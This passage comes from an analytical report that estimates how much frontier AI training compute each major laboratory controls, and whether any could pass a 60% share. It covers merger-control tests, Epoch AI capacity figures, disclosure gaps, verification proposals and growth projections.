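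That gives the suppliers several ways to put pressure on Anthropic. The prospectus warns that they can see its prices and could favour their own models. But each supplier has less leverage because there are others. If Amazon refused to supply more chips, Anthropic could ask Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, though it might wait a long time and pay more. The sums also do not establish who chooses Anthropic's training runs. Counting Anthropic's compute with DeepMind's would give Google 45% on the December 2025 estimates, still below the line, but Anthropic could be counted with Amazon on much the same grounds.

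EU merger law treats two companies as one when one can exercise decisive influence over the other, through shares, contracts or any other means. The power to block the other company's budget or its choice of senior managers can be enough, but the change of control has to be lasting.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect another company's policy, for example with a veto. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest gives full legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, can investigate when one company's control over another rises from one level to the next. It applied these tests in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

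The case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI looked strong. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion invested, and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. For years it had also been OpenAI's only supplier of compute. The CMA believes that exclusive supply of compute could, in certain circumstances, amount to material influence or control by itself. Its investigation followed the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he returned to OpenAI within days.

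The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal. Microsoft's support helped him return, but so did a threat to resign by a large majority of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI had since found other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusivity. It kept a right of first refusal over new capacity but allowed OpenAI to build more with others, mainly for research and training. This last change weighed heavily in the decision, so the answer might have been different a few months earlier. The CMA added that its finding that it lacked jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

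De facto control is a better test for the red line than material influence. If material influence were enough, Microsoft and OpenAI would count as one actor even though OpenAI chose its own models and was arranging compute elsewhere. A laboratory with two influential backers could also belong to two actors, which would make the shares of compute add up to more than 100%.

However, the forecaster cannot rely on regulators to apply the test. The CMA invited comments on the partnership in December 2023 and reached its decision fifteen months later, in March 2025 (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). At the companies' request, it also removed many of the details about Microsoft's leverage from the published text, so an outsider could not have reached the conclusion independently.

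### Models on someone else's cloud

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds, and it is unclear which company's compute the chips serving them should count as. Anthropic pays for these chips and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total, of which they make up roughly 10%. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft served its models and, before 2026, recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks its figure for OpenAI probably leaves these chips out. Including them could increase OpenAI's capacity by up to about 25%, which would raise its share of the five laboratories' total from 28% to 33%.

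Revenue is a poor guide to whether chips that run a developer's models should count towards its capacity. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns by hosting its models, yet the chips do the same work as before. It is more useful to ask whether the developer could switch the chips to research. As Epoch AI notes, a developer may be unable to redirect chips in another company's cloud, and chips it cannot redirect should not count. Counting only final training runs avoids the problem.

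### Mergers and joint projects

When two laboratories merge, the forecaster should add their shares together from the first full quarter after the deal closes and count them separately before then. The rule divides each run between two quarters, so each half should go to whoever controlled the laboratory in that quarter. If laboratories with 35% and 30% complete a merger in February, they count as one actor with 65% from April and, if nothing else changes, cross the red line at the end of September.

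A merger that takes a developer across the red line should be taken seriously even though the amount of compute stays the same, because the forecast concerns the number of independent organisations and a merger removes one. A rental moves chips but leaves both companies free to train models.

Most acquisitions will matter much less. SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, in 2026, and the two companies' teams develop models together. Epoch AI expects to group their compute from now on, which seems right. Companies can also absorb a laboratory without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired staff from the developer Inflection AI and acquired some of its assets. In such cases, the forecaster should ask who directs the next training run.

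A state-run joint project should count as one actor if a single body decides what the pooled chips will train. Public money, common safety rules or a shared data centre would not make the participating laboratories a single actor, because each could still choose its own models. If the laboratories gave the project some of their chips and kept their own programmes, the project would be an additional actor, and only the runs it directed would count towards its share.

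The measurement could also miss such a project, because the rule counts only released models with documented compute, and a government might release no models and publish no compute figures. If the five American laboratories joined a secret project, their runs would drop out of the count, and the measured leader might be a much smaller company in another country. The forecaster should therefore treat the creation of the project as direct evidence against distributed development, without waiting for two quarters of data.

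### The default unit

The laboratory that directs the training run should remain the default actor, but laboratories under the same de facto control should count as one. The forecast is about organisations that can build frontier models, and a laboratory is the smallest unit that decides to build one. The laboratory's name is usually public when a model comes out, whereas the chips' owner may not be. Contracts like the one for Colossus 1 do not affect the count until they lead to a released model.

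The forecaster needs a test of control that takes minutes to apply. One option is to count two laboratories as one actor when one company holds most of the votes in both, can appoint most of both boards, or a competition authority has found that it controls both. Investment and supply contracts would not be enough, so OpenAI would count separately from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

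This default hides how much laboratories depend on the companies that rent them chips. Five laboratories could each hold 20% of training compute while renting every chip from the same cloud company, which could shut any of them out when its contract ended. Development would count as perfectly distributed under the rule. But the forecast would be in danger, because it requires laboratories that can train without a rival's permission, and most of the large cloud companies build their own models. A forecaster can guard against this by recording the largest chip owner's share next to the largest laboratory's. The largest owner is Google, and its share of about 25% is not yet cause for alarm.

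## Can the share be worked out from public disclosures?

Outsiders can estimate how many chips each large American laboratory can use, though the high estimate for a laboratory is sometimes more than twice the low one. The share used in the rule is much harder to work out. Calculating it requires the FLOP of every large final training run, and most leading developers no longer publish enough to determine that.

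### Where the figures come from

| Source | What it measures | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' statements | Power, chips or, rarely, a training run | Whenever the developer chooses |
| Epoch AI's model database | FLOP of individual models | Some months after release, if at all |
| Power and satellite imagery | Capacity of one site | During construction or soon after |
| Chip sales | Chips sold by each designer | Quarterly, often before the chips are running |
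| Securities filings | Spending and contracts | Quarterly, once a company has listed |
| Notices to regulators | Whether a model passes a legal threshold | Mostly never |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, measured in power. Others have announced clusters of chips, but a cluster can be much larger than any training run on it. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed the next year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Meta never released Behemoth, so it would not count under the rule.

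Of these sources, only Epoch AI's model database uses the rule's own unit. When a developer says how many chips it used and for how long, it is easy to estimate the compute by multiplying chips, days and the peak rate, then reducing the result because chips never sustain their peak. It is harder for closed models, whose developers keep the weights and usually the training details private. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. There seems to be no published FLOP estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so they would not be counted under the rule as written.

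Data centers are hard to hide, so Epoch AI can estimate a site's power and computing capacity from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. The images can also supply dates that companies omit. For example, they indicated that SpaceX's Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a model or serve customers.

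Ranking sites by power can also give the wrong order for compute. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, the most of any known AI data centre, while Colossus 2 draws 946. Yet Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by compute, at about 1.1 million H100e. Colossus 2 provides nearly 1,200 H100e per megawatt, while the Amazon Trainium2 chips that fill much of New Carlisle provide about 750.

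Chip sales give the best estimate of the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases its figures on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and news reports. Its figures for who bought the chips are less certain. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI (2026) relies on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Even a perfect list of buyers would omit laboratories that rent their chips from cloud companies.

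Sellers also book revenue before the chips are running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

Securities filings are more trustworthy than leaks, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But they report dollars rather than computing power, and their categories rarely match what a forecaster wants. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities". Most of that was shared AI research, but it also included staff, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI treats the figure as only weak evidence that Google DeepMind used around a million H100e for research.

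A supplier's filing can put an upper limit on a customer's spending. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that no customer outside its top two provided more than 10% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The top two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Epoch AI could infer that Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate in their contract.

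Regulators receive better figures than the public does. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 operations, and to provide documentation that includes training compute if regulators ask for it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their training compute. California's and New York's frontier-model laws apply above 10^26 operations and require developers to publish their approach to safety, not their compute. A public notice therefore gives at best a minimum for a model's training compute, and would not distinguish Grok 4 from a model that had barely passed the European threshold.

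### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, though its chart labelled the last figure an estimate. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts into chips as follows:

1. Decide what the gigawatts measure. They could refer to the computing equipment alone ("IT power") or to the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability. It is the more common usage in the industry, and the other reading would leave OpenAI with a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e.
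2. Allow for rounding and error. This gives a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.
3. Work out which chips use the power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the chips it added each year probably resembled what Nvidia sold that year, shifted by about a quarter. By the end of 2025 that meant about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every newer Blackwell chip.
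4. Find the power per chip. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200, the Blackwell chip used for this calculation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.
5. Convert. At that mix, 4,240 watts supply 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI also had older and less efficient chips, and the full model comes out at about 890. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.74 million H100e.

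The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Much of the uncertainty on the low side comes from the first step. More careful work on chip specifications would not remove it, but OpenAI could with a one-sentence disclosure.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are annual totals, so Epoch AI first estimates OpenAI's spending rate at the end of 2025 and then divides by the price of renting a chip. If spending grew smoothly, the annual rate by then was about $24 billion. Epoch AI's result of 1.64 million H100e would then imply a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, slightly above the $1.30 to $1.60 in a survey of rental prices from August 2025.

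The spending and power estimates differ by only 6%, which is reassuring because they come from different information. They agree less closely for the end of 2024, where spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed the power figures itself, and because the spending method needs an extra step to turn a year's total into a figure for a single date.

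Estimating final training compute from the number of chips adds far more uncertainty than the chip count itself. Suppose OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100e for research and training, as in 2025, and put 9.6% of that half into final runs, the share Denain and Wu estimated for 2024. If the chips ran at a fifth of their peak rate, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP of final training in 90 days. But final runs could easily take 5% to 20% of research and training compute, and the chips could sustain 15% to 30% of their peak. Final training compute would then be between 1 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, an eightfold range, while the top of the interval for chips is less than twice the bottom.

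The same method works less well for Anthropic, which has never published its capacity. Epoch AI uses a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor with a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic also uses a mixture of Trainium, Google and Nvidia chips, but raising Trainium's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. The large Amazon sites that serve Anthropic account for 500,000 to 700,000 of the 1.19 million H100e in Epoch AI's estimate.

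### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Better evidence on Anthropic arrived with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the total down:

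| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The first two rows come from the prospectus, and Tom's Hardware estimated the other two. On these figures, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

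By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 46% more capacity than Anthropic at the end of 2025. But if Anthropic was already using 66% of its chips for training, research and internal work by then, and OpenAI was using 50% of its own for research and training, OpenAI's lead in compute for building models was only about 11%. This is only an illustration, because the 66% and 50% figures come from different years.

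Anthropic did not disclose its compute capacity in gigawatts, the percentages of its chip mix, or how it divides compute between training, research and serving. It described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A forecaster therefore cannot work out how much of the $5.93 billion went to final training runs. Part of it paid for Anthropic's staff to use Claude, which is not training.

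The dollar figures also don't give a reliable number of chips. At $1.30 to $2 per H100e-hour, $8.945 billion over six months would pay for an average of about 1.0 to 1.6 million H100e. But Anthropic's prices may fall outside that range. If its May contract with SpaceX had covered only Colossus 1, the $1.25 billion a month would have come to about $6 per H100e-hour. The contract also covered part of Colossus 2, which lowers the price by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

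The long-term contracts are less useful here than the half-year expenses, though they attracted more attention. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave one total, while Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic had left its own total blank, but a figure was available by November, when Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* put long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Totals like these cover many years and mix fixed minimums with optional purchases, so they reveal almost nothing about a particular quarter.

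Forecasters can still use individual contracts to anticipate changes in a developer's share. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX has grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which the companies expect in December 2026. A forecast based on the May contract would miss more than half of that amount.

SpaceX's filings are more informative about capacity. SpaceX stated in its May 2026 prospectus that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1.0 gigawatt, and a later investor presentation gave the same figure for 31 March. Using this figure and the company's chip counts, Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's laboratory had 587,000 to 787,000 H100e at the end of 2025, a narrower range than for any other laboratory. SpaceX did not say how much was running then, and Epoch AI allows a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second phase was already working.

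The company's spending figures are harder to use. Depreciation on its GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, and "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose by about $1.85 billion. The second figure combines rented chips with the running costs of SpaceX's own sites, and SpaceX did not give the 2024 level. Its AI segment also includes X, formerly Twitter. None of these figures separates training from serving users.

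SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, disclosed a contract between them in its prospectus months before Anthropic's own prospectus appeared. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pointed out the contract's $1.25 billion a month while Anthropic's filing was still confidential. More financial disclosures should follow, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will have to report FLOP. Anthropic will have to report to investors every quarter once it is listed, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has postponed its own listing to next year.

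### The bias in "documented"

Suppose developer A discloses 50 units of training compute, B discloses 20, and C uses 60 but discloses nothing. A's documented share is 50 out of 70, or 71%, which puts it over the red line because it disclosed its compute and C did not. A's true share is 50 out of 130, or 38%.

The error can also hide a real crossing. If C had used 200 units, it would have held 74% of the true total, but the documented figures would still show A at 71% and C at zero. The forecaster would correctly conclude that one developer was far ahead, but would think it was A instead of C.

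Collecting more disclosures won't remove the bias in these estimates, because developers don't choose at random what to publish. A company that releases its weights has less reason to conceal how it trained them. A company selling stock must disclose a good deal, and one that has just built an enormous cluster may want to advertise it. If the leading developers disclose less as the stakes rise, shares estimated from public disclosures will become less accurate just when the red line matters most.

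The forecaster can deal with missing compute by calculating a range instead of a single share:

lowest share = D_A ÷ (D_A + D_O + H_O)

highest share = (D_A + H_A) ÷ (D_A + H_A + D_O)

D_A is A's documented compute and D_O is everyone else's. H_A and H_O are the largest amounts that A and the others could plausibly have left undocumented. A's share is lowest if A has disclosed everything and the others have left H_O undocumented, and highest in the reverse case.

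In the example, if A has hidden nothing and the others have hidden at most 60 units, A's share is between 38% and 71%. If A could have hidden 20 units of its own, the top of the range rises to 78%. A crossing is certain only if A's lowest possible share is above 60%, which here means the others have hidden less than about 13 units. If A's highest possible share is 60% or less, there was no crossing. Otherwise, the forecaster should record the question as unresolved rather than choose the answer they prefer.

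It is hard to choose a sensible value for H. A laboratory's chips set a physical limit on its training, but the limit is very loose. Running at peak rate for 90 days, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would perform about fifty times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. With a limit that high for each closed laboratory, no developer's lowest share would come near 60%. Setting a tighter limit requires assuming how much of the hardware goes into final runs, which brings back the eightfold uncertainty.

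Bounds are much more useful for capacity than for training runs. Even if one of the five laboratories were at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, that laboratory would have had no more than 44% of their combined capacity at the end of 2025. Public information could therefore rule out a crossing of the red line measured in chips, but not one measured in training runs.

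### Would xAI have crossed in 2025?

Epoch AI's largest published estimates for individual training runs are for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025. But by Epoch AI's central estimates, xAI had the least capacity of the five American laboratories at the end of both 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2024 it had 203,000 H100e, only slightly less than Anthropic's 209,000, while OpenAI and DeepMind each had about twice as much.

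These facts are compatible because a company with relatively few customers to serve can put most of its machines into one run. xAI had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation at Colossus 1 by February 2025, and 150,000 H100s running at a fifth of their peak rate could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about 97 days. OpenAI had many more chips but also many more users and experiments.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the rule assigns half of its 5 × 10^26 FLOP to each of the first two quarters of that year. Counting only this run, xAI would exceed 60% in a quarter unless its rivals had at least 1.7 × 10^26 of documented FLOP in the same quarter. For the first quarter, that means published estimates totalling 3.3 × 10^26 for rival models released between April and September. The second quarter needs the same total for rival models released between July and December. If the estimates fell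 short in both quarters, xAI would have crossed the red line.

Public disclosures may well fall short. Epoch AI compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with GPT-4.5 but did not give a FLOP figure. The quarterly total also requires figures for the main Google and Anthropic models of those months, and Epoch AI's data on closed models becomes sparse in this period. Without these figures, open-weight models would have to fill the gap on their own, with two-thirds as much compute as Grok 4, which seems unlikely.

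A rough estimate of a rival's compute may not settle the matter either, as in the second half of 2024. xAI released Grok 3 in the same month as GPT-4.5, February 2025, so the rule assigns both training runs to the last two quarters of 2024. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, if the chips ran at a fifth of peak. Grok 3 probably took no more compute than Grok 4. If we use Grok 4's figure as a ceiling and leave out all other developers, xAI's share would be at most 80% with the low estimate for GPT-4.5 and at most 47% with the high one, so uncertainty about that one model could put xAI on either side of the line.

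xAI's true share of final training in early 2025 was probably below 60%. Its rivals needed only two-thirds of Grok 4's compute between them to keep it there, and several of them had more chips. If the documented figures had shown a crossing, the forecaster would most likely have been reacting to a lack of published data. The rule therefore needs an extra condition: a crossing should count in full only if the lowest share is above 60%. With today's disclosures that condition will rarely hold, so the rule will rarely give a firm answer.

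### What better measurement would take

The easiest improvement would be a standard quarterly report from each large developer. It would list the FLOP and training dates of each released model above the cut-off, and the chip-hours spent on training, other research and serving users. The dates would replace the rough half-and-half method of assigning runs to quarters. Developers already collect most of this information to run their clusters and pay their bills.

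A developer could still misreport. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider checks the notice before granting access. A check after training would be enough for the red line. An auditor could compare a laboratory's reported chip-hours with its cloud suppliers' records. This would work well for Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all their chips. Google owns its data centres, so an auditor would have to inspect its internal records.

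Governments that distrust each other would need much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how to check large-scale AI development without exposing models, data or code, even when a state is determined to cheat. To establish a share, inspectors would have to confirm that each declared run happened as described, that no other large runs took place in known data centres, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. If the first check fails, the leader's own figure is wrong. If either of the others fails, the total leaves out C's 60 units.

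One proposal uses power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. An inspector would re-run parts of a declared training run on separate, trusted chips to see whether the results matched, and would check that the declared work added up to the sensor estimate. Other proposals would record the traffic between chips or build security features into the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade all these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about the deception and how loyal they were.

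The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites some experts who think verification hardware could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and others who think it is impossible. But the Board also lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and use, among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for the red line than for an arms-control treaty, because the forecaster needs very little of the confidential information. Developers could give their figures to an auditor, who would add them up in private. Publishing exact shares would still reveal too much, because a leader that saw its share reported as 50% would know that its rivals' combined compute equalled its own. The auditor could instead publish only whether any developer had exceeded 60% that quarter.

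## How close is any developer to 60 percent?

No developer is close to 60 percent by computing capacity. OpenAI, the largest of the five big American laboratories, had about 28% of their combined capacity at the end of 2025. Capacity includes chips used for research and for serving customers, so it is only a proxy for the compute used in final training runs, which is what the rule counts.

| Laboratory | Capacity, million H100e | 90% interval | Share | Highest plausible share | Growth needed to reach 60% |
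|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28% | 42% | 3.8× |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 26% | 44% | 4.3× |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19% | 33% | 6.2× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16% | 31% | 7.7× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10% | 16% | 13.4× |

Epoch AI published the capacities and intervals in September 2026 and does not appear to have updated them since. The last three columns are calculated from those figures. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher figure, 635,000 H100e, but using it would change OpenAI's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

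A laboratory's highest plausible share is calculated with its own compute at the top of its interval and the other four laboratories' compute at the bottom of theirs. DeepMind has a higher one than OpenAI because its interval is much wider. If the five errors were independent, the chance of all of them being at least this extreme, in these directions, would be about one in three million. They aren't fully independent, since several estimates rest on the same chip sales figures. But an error in those figures would tend to move several laboratories' estimates in the same direction, which changes their shares less than errors in opposite directions would.

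The last column holds the other four laboratories' compute constant. OpenAI would then need about 6.6 million H100e to reach 60%, which is more than all five laboratories had combined.

### From chips to training runs

OpenAI could still have more than 60% of final training compute if it put a larger fraction of its chips into final runs than its rivals did. Its fraction would have to be 3.8 times theirs, the same multiple as in the table. SpaceXAI's fraction would have to be more than 13 times that of its rivals.

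A gap of 3.8 times seems unlikely to last, though it is possible in a single quarter. Among the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the share of research and training spending that went into final runs differed by a factor of about 2.4 at most. The differences could be larger over a few months, because one laboratory may be in the middle of a very large run while another is running experiments for its next model. Requiring two consecutive quarters removes some of these timing effects, but probably not all.

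OpenAI may not have had the most compute available for building models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, slightly less than the tentative figure of one million for DeepMind.

The estimates also omit every developer outside the five. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that the five developers probably have the most capacity, and that leading Chinese laboratories belong in principle among the frontier developers it wants to track. If those laboratories had used all the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, about a million H100e, OpenAI's share would fall from 28% to about 24%. Epoch AI also knows little about the frontier work inside Microsoft and Amazon, which could be using a lot of compute. Adding any of these developers would lower the shares in the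 table, so omitting them can't hide a share above 60%.

### Shares of all the world's AI compute

OpenAI's share of all the AI compute running in the world is lower, between 10% and 15%, depending on how long chips wait between sale and first use. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought the five laboratories together probably had less than half of the world's running compute. Based on its September estimates, they had 38% if the delay was one quarter and 51% if it was two quarters. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, running models whose weights anyone can download, and other kinds of AI.

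OpenAI would have needed about 9 to 12 times its capacity to hold 60% of the world's compute, assuming everyone else's capacity stayed the same. The world total still affects how far the leaders can grow, because they can rent chips that other companies now use.

### How long would it take to reach 60%?

A laboratory's share grows only if the laboratory adds capacity faster than its rivals. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 are rougher than those for 2025, particularly for DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e. The central estimates give these changes:

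| Laboratory | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2025 | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26% | 28% | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 26% | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 14% | 19% | 5.7× |
| Meta | 17% | 16% | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 14% | 10% | 3.0× |

Total capacity roughly quadrupled, but the largest share held by any one developer barely changed. It was 29% at the end of 2024, when DeepMind probably led, and 28% a year later. Even rapid growth may do little for a company's share if its competitors are growing just as fast.

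At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 0.40 units of capacity for each unit its four rivals had together. At a 60% share it would have 1.5, so the ratio has to rise by a factor of 3.77. If OpenAI's capacity grows r times as fast as its rivals' each year, the wait is:

years to reach 60% = log(3.77) ÷ log(r)

| OpenAI's growth compared with its rivals' | r | Years from the end of 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
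| As in 2025 | 1.11 | about 12 | around 2038 |
| Fourfold a year against threefold | 1.33 | 4.6 | August 2030 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 1.9 | late November 2027 |

The middle row uses growth rates from Epoch AI, which compares OpenAI's recent fourfold growth with a world stock of AI compute that tripled in 2025. But OpenAI's four rivals also grew about fourfold that year, so the 2030 date requires them to slow down while OpenAI does not. If every laboratory kept its 2025 growth rate, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI long before OpenAI reached 60%. None of these dates is a prediction, since few companies keep up fourfold growth for long.

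OpenAI could grow twice as fast as its rivals if they stopped competing for chips. A lab that falls behind may earn more by renting its machines to the leader than by training on them, as SpaceX has begun to do with Colossus 1. Each chip rented this way widens the gap between the two by two chips, because the leader gains one and the rival loses one.

The rule would be slow to reflect such a change. Suppose OpenAI passed 60% in late November 2027 and its share of final training compute exactly matched its share of capacity. Its first two full quarters above 60% would end in June 2028, but the forecaster would not calculate its share for the second of those quarters until the end of March 2029.

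### The plans for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that its capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low-double-digit range" in 2027 and roughly 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Mint. It estimated that Anthropic would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 7 or 8 in 2027. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, dates the higher Anthropic figure to the end of 2027. OpenAI described its lead as "materially ahead and widening".

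OpenAI's lead over Anthropic widens in gigawatts, but whether the ratio between them also grows depends on what "low double digits" means. OpenAI had 1.36 times Anthropic's power at the end of 2025. If it reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027, it will have 1.5 to 1.7 times as much. If it reaches 10, it will have 1.25 to 1.4 times as much, about the same ratio as in 2025.

Even with the planned 12 gigawatts, OpenAI wouldn't cross the red line. It would hold 60% only if its rivals had no more than 8 gigawatts between them, and it estimates that Anthropic alone will have 7 or 8. That leaves at most 1 gigawatt for DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together, but DeepMind was probably already using about 1.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, given the efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for Google's chips. Power isn't an exact measure of compute, but differences between chips are too small to change this conclusion.

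The memo may also understate Anthropic's compute, since OpenAI wrote it before Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX. By August, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expected both companies to have more than 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). If he is right, Anthropic will have closed much of the gap with OpenAI within a year.

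Spending also suggests that Anthropic is catching up. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times as high as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times.

Much of Anthropic's future spending is hard to undo. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that, in an earlier, confidential version of its prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The main exception was SpaceX's contracts, worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which could end with 90 days' notice. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the SpaceX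 total had risen to as much as $120.5 billion by the public filing. Anthropic's most flexible large supply of chips therefore comes from a rival laboratory's parent, and a cancellation could shift both companies' shares of compute within a few months.

OpenAI has also raised the compute target it gives investors, from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). But plans and signed contracts don't show how much compute is already running. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports OpenAI's claim that it had secured 10 gigawatts in the United States years early. It had signed contracts for 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, so much of the total can't have been running. OpenAI had also paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway.

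SpaceX could upset these projections. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that Elon Musk aims to add 10 gigawatts in 2027 to the 3 that SpaceX already has. Analysts thought this possible if nearly everything went right. Suppose SpaceX succeeds, and OpenAI has 12 gigawatts from other suppliers and Anthropic has 7.5. If SpaceX kept all 13 gigawatts for its own laboratory, that laboratory would lead with 40% of the three companies' capacity. If it rented the new 10 to Anthropic, Anthropic would lead with 54%. Both shares are below 60%, and counting DeepMind and Meta would lower them further.

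### Two leaders and no crossing

OpenAI and Anthropic could together hold most of the world's AI compute without either crossing the red line. Epoch AI estimates that they held a combined 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In its deliberately simple illustration, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

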